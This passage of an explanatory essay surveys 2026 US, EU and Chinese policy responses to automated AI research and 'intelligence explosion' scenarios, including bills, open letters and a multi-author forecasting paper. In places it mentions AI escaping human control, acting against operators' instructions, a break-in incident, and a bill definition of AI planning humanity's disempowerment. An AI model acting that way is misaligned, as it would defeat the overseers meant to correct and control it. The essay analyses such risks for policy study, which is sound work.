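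Axios was reporting on the group's next proposal, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. That date is a policy target, not a prediction. A politician who knew only that the group had gone from "2027" to "2040" could easily think the forecasters had lost confidence in short timelines.

### Senator Banks's letters

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, used the idea of self-improvement in three letters to the Trump administration in 2026. The first, dated 13 May, appears in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Banks thought the most meaningful threshold yet proposed might be AI that outperforms humans at making AI breakthroughs and developing more powerful systems. He wrote that this could lead to "rapid and self-reinforcing improvements", which is the process Good called an intelligence explosion, though Banks did not use that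 term. He concluded, "America must reach this threshold before the PRC."

Companies' safety policies treat much the same ability as a reason for precautions, but Banks treated it mainly as a goal to reach first. He defined superintelligence as AI that can do anything a human can "but much, much better", and added that nobody had settled whether people could keep powerful AI under control. But Banks does not explain in the letter how a country should hurry towards a point beyond which it may lose that control.

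Banks's letter of 5 June puts more weight on the danger. President Trump had just issued an order on AI and cybersecurity, which told agencies to develop a classified, formally voluntary process for assessing frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that Banks supported the order but wanted the testing to account for AI that can improve itself without human intervention. Amodei went further in his response to the order, proposing mandatory outside tests for dangers including loss of control and autonomous self-improvement, and powers for governments to block high-risk deployments.

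In August, Banks turned to models that companies use internally and have not released. In *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he asked, among other things, when companies expected AI to become "capable of substantially accelerating AI research and development". This is a better question about timelines than most witnesses have answered, because it concerns an event that matters to policy and can be measured, though not easily. METR's November report on Anthropic in effect gave one answer, that this had probably happened already.

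### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, between the second and third of these letters, employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the statement the next day. The list later grew to 1,324 names, according to Willison, including Pachocki, Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

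The open letter refers to "automated AI development" where OpenAI's 2023 strategy referred to "takeoff". The signatories could agree that companies were automating research without agreeing on when AGI would arrive or how fast events would move afterward. They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking for preparations to coordinate later, a request he strongly supported.

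The statement did not specify what pacing would involve. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes first identifying which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would then have incentives to move computing power and staff to new applications or to safety research. Kokotajlo made a blunter proposal to the Senate. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to perhaps 10 per cent. He also suggested checking whether the companies are really pacing themselves by looking for a downward bend in the trend lines towards automated research.

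### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

That summer, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill and presented it as a direct response to the employees' statement. A date stamp in the draft's file suggests that work on the text may have begun on 9 July, before the statement came out. MeriTalk dates their announcement to 29 August.

In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides warns that the government cannot track how fast AI is taking over research inside the labs, or when AI makes "a sudden, dramatic leap". Whitesides spoke of letting "machines train machines". The announcement mentions gradual acceleration, a discontinuity and superintelligence, but the bill is about something much more ordinary.

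The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) never mentions superintelligence and uses "self-improving" only in its title. It covers the ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of an artificial intelligence system". This is the wide sense of self-improvement, since the AI may be working on any AI system and need not change or understand itself. It also includes the narrow sense, in which an AI rewrites its own program.

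The bill would do three things:

1. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would assess trends in this ability.
2. Before agreeing to test a frontier model, the director would have to obtain the developer's promise to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build it. The developer might have to hand over its own internal metrics, an estimate of how much of this work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.
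3. The test itself would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously.

These agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the disclosure can decline testing, and the evaluators might then learn less than they do now. The agreements also apply to testing before deployment, so a model that a company never releases might not be tested, though the company would have to disclose, if asked, that it had used that model to build one it did release.

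The figures could also mislead, because how much of the work AI had done is a poor guide to how much faster progress has become. Asking for the method helps, since an evaluator would at least know what the company had counted. The bill would help the government observe the pace of progress, which only partly meets the employees' request for tools to control it.

### Three legal definitions

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three listed characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 uses a shorter definition, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils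 bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI.

| Bill | What the AI can do | Self-improvement | What depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals; match or exceed people in most domains; potentially modify itself in ways that might escape control | Required, in a sense close to the narrow one | Studies and advice to Congress |
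| Whitesides–Harrigan | Autonomously help with or carry out AI research; no definition of superintelligence | The wide sense | What developers disclose and evaluators test |
| Sanders–Casar | Match or exceed people across a broad range of domains, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Not mentioned | A permanent ban |

An AI that only matches people, which most forecasters would call AGI, can satisfy the ability test in either definition of superintelligence. If a forecaster told Hawley's committee to expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2032, the bill's term might apply from 2028, at the start of the takeoff instead of its end. There would then be no separate term for the four years in between, which most of the argument about takeoff concerns.

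The third part of the Hawley–Blumenthal definition requires the capacity to "independently modify or enhance its own functions". Read strictly, this would exclude an AI that can design and train a far more capable successor but can't alter itself, along with every later successor that has the same limit, however capable. A lawyer could answer that a developer might easily give such an AI access to its own program, or that an AI enhances its own functions when it writes itself better tools. The bill also lists "automated AI development capabilities" among the things the government must study, so its drafters also had in mind AI that builds other AI.

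Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is far broader. Any one of seven conditions is enough, including an AI system acting against an instruction or outside the scope its operators intended. The definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it might also cover minor deviations, such as a chatbot writing 600 words when its user asked for 500.

### Speculative or unworkable?

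Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Whitesides–Harrigan bill has advanced far in Congress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the Senate bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the House bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced.

One objection to defining superintelligence in law is that nobody has built it. At the April roundtable, Atkinson doubted that AI would kill everyone but still wanted more research into how it works. His position suggests a reply, which is that a government can study a possibility without expecting it to happen. This reply is much weaker as a defence of a ban or a licence, which may stop useful work because of something that never happens. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill mostly avoids the objection, since companies already use AI to do AI research.

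The Hawley–Blumenthal wording is also arguably unworkable as a test, because an AI must "potentially" have an ability that could "plausibly" circumvent control, and no experiment can show that a system lacks a potential ability. The definition also includes "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", so an AI that surpassed every human at every task but was demonstrably safe would not count as superintelligent.

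But no company's duties depend on that wording, because the bill's testing requirement applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which a developer can count. The definition matters mainly for the Energy Department's advice to Congress, which could cover nationalisation. Developers would have to take part in the testing and give the department the information it requests, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a model to pass, although Reason (2025) described it as requiring developers to submit information for "testing and approval". *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute that Bourgon runs, found "a handful of small issues" and otherwise welcomed the bill.

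Sanders and Casar cannot use the same defence, because their ban depends on the definition. Existing models already match or exceed most people in mathematics, programming and much else. A court would have to decide whether that is "a broad range of domains", and a developer could not know in advance whether its next model was illegal.

Regulating full recursive self-improvement rather than superintelligence, as Narayanan prefers, avoids some of this, because an inspector can observe how a laboratory works more easily than how intelligent its AI is. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published late in 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, has a similar target and asks Congress to act on the danger of "automated AI R&D". Such a law still has to define human involvement. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill asks for an estimate of work done "without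 human review", and a company could keep that estimate near zero by having a manager briefly approve each step.

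## "Intelligence explosion" in expert warnings and diplomacy

The bills before Congress avoid the phrase "intelligence explosion", but it returned in autumn 2026 in a warning to governments about automated AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so the warning doesn't commit their employers.

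### A definition with a speed in it

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". Good's argument gave no speed and started from a machine already far above human level. The new definition doesn't require such a machine, or any single machine. The acceleration could start with millions of copies of an AI that is only as good as human experts, and the pace could build gradually.

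An event can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a machine smarter than any person took fifty years to design a better one, and its successor took another fifty. People would eventually fall far behind, as Good expected, but far too slowly to meet the new definition. If automated researchers instead made three years of progress in three months and then ran out of ideas, with AI still worse than people in many fields, only the new definition would apply.

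The required speed is also vague. Fitting two years of progress into eleven months takes just over twice the normal pace, while fitting five years into one month takes sixty times the normal pace. METR thought Anthropic had probably reached double the normal pace on well-specified tasks, which would fit two years of progress into twelve months and fall just short of the mildest reading. Chan and colleagues say in a note that "precisely operationalizing" an intelligence explosion is tricky and leave this for future work.

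Other researchers used the term differently that year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even to cases where AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", producing exponential growth. But if each generation brought a larger gain in less time, growth would be faster than exponential. The study also found that AI researchers disagreed about whether such an explosion is possible.

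### How strong is the evidence?

Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone. A company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips may have to wait years for new factories. They begin by estimating how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which gives

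10^13 / 500,000 = 20 million

researchers' worth of work a day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as existing models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity, which would leave nothing for customers.

Even 20 million researchers could run out of easy improvements. To allow for this, Chan and colleagues use the ratio λ/β from Google DeepMind's definition of a Foom, which they call *r*. When it is above 1, extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress accelerates. Earlier work on three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages for λ and β are 1.40 and 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes

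(1/2)^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 76 per cent

as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This result is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* is 1.1 and β is unchanged, the same formula gives about five years instead of 17 months, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The 90 per cent range for *r* extends below 1 in two of the three areas. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may overstate how productive software research was. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

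Chan and colleagues considered four other obstacles:

| Obstacle | Evidence | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Limited data suggest there can be no software explosion if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must | Better predictions from small experiments |
| Training data | The supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028 | Models learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable results |
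| Research tasks that are hard to automate | Theoretical models suggest that fast enough automation could overcome them, but there are no data on which tasks these will be | Automate the other tasks quickly |
| Time | Training runs can take three months or more | Keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one |

They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, and that AI's contribution to research has not reached the necessary threshold but is probably approaching it. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though much of it is indirect. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views of present-day AI-assisted research. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets, and a laboratory where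 AI writes most of the code fits either description.

Summaries left out some of the paper's caution. Olson (2026) wrote in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that AI able to automate its own improvement "will" create an explosion, where the paper used "could", though the article later explained that this was far from certain. Chan and colleagues wrote of "superhuman" systems that might surpass people in some fields but not others. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, called these systems "superintelligent" in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

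### Requests to governments

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to tell governments how fast AI is progressing, how much of the research AI does, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help to estimate *r*. Governments might also place auditors inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants.

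They also ask governments to develop ways to control an explosion, such as limits on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period and the option to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. They want countries to say whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and to rehearse an explosion in war games. They also ask for emergency plans covering job losses, international instability and loss of control. Most of this has to be ready beforehand, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

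GovAI calls the limit on abilities a "speed limit", as Amodei later did. Setting one requires a way to measure progress, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know how best to combine gains in efficiency and ability into a single measure. They also warn that a badly designed limit might let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

They acknowledge, much as Kapoor and colleagues argue, that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. The development of such AI could still be an intelligence explosion by their definition, which is based only on progress in AI.

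### Plainer words in the safety report and the EU code

Six of the paper's authors, including Bengio and Hinton, also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a broad expert assessment that Bengio chairs. It describes similar possibilities in plainer language. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report discusses loss of control separately and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. Chan and colleagues cite the report on loss of control and on the difficulty of using AI to supervise AI, but not as evidence that an intelligence explosion could happen.

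The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models, and the abilities they have to consider include self-improvement and automating AI research. The code does not use the terms "takeoff" or "intelligence explosion". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the AI Act among the official documents that treat AI developing new AI as a key concern.

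This wording has a practical advantage for regulators because a company can test whether a model can do AI research before progress accelerates, while a rule triggered by an explosion would apply only afterwards. Chan and colleagues nevertheless argue that existing reporting rules, including the EU code and laws in California and New York, are inadequate because they either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which figures to report.

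### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November the term appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, in an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, and major risks to human survival might even arise.

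The Chinese phrase is 智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*. *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and *baofa* is the usual word for the eruption of a volcano or the outbreak of a war. A bomb exploding would be 爆炸, *baozha*. "Intelligence explosion" is therefore a fair translation, but "surge of intelligence" is also possible. The essay doesn't define the phrase or mention Good. Its reference to AI developing its own goals makes the technical meaning much more likely, but doesn't indicate how fast such an explosion would be.

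The essay's proposals are milder than its warning. It calls for red lines, early-warning systems and lasting human control of AI, but recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It doesn't propose slowing or monitoring automated AI research. It gives much more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, and it criticises unilateral export controls.

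The essay shows that the Party journal's editors consider the idea fit to print, but it does not commit the Chinese government to a policy. The editors probably noticed the sentence about an explosion, because 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on the journal's website, repeated it eleven days later. The essay also quotes a July speech by President Xi Jinping, but that sentence is not part of the quotation and should not be attributed to him.

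### "SI" and AI

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that the US and China would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump had proposed the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly, Российская газета reported in *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026).

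China's published accounts of the agreement do not mention a change of name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, lists eight outcomes using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The evidence that China accepted the new name therefore comes from the White House.

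Yudkowsky was already using "superintelligence" in 2001, and Bostrom made it the title of a book, although ChinaTechNews.com credits Trump with coining the term. Both writers meant intelligence far beyond the human level. Trump uses the term for all AI. In that sense, ChatGPT is already a "super intelligence", and a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 makes no sense. Anyone who knew only the older meaning could easily take the American announcement to mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines far smarter than people.

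The matching sentences suggest that diplomats negotiated the text and let each government keep its own term. Since both governments published them, they are better evidence of an agreement than one leader's remarks. But they commit the two countries only to further talks and a communication channel, and do not limit AI or the pace of research. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could already qualify under the Chinese wording, but under the older meaning of superintelligence the channel would have no use until somebody built a superintelligent system.

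Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but not how to define it. After the change of name, he could have meant AI far beyond human ability or simply AI.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI" must mean AI in general here, because under the older meaning the promise would not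 cover any existing weapon.

At the White House in September, Xi had already called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Bessent's remark alone is evidence of what an American official thought the leaders had agreed, but not of a text that either government could hold the other to.
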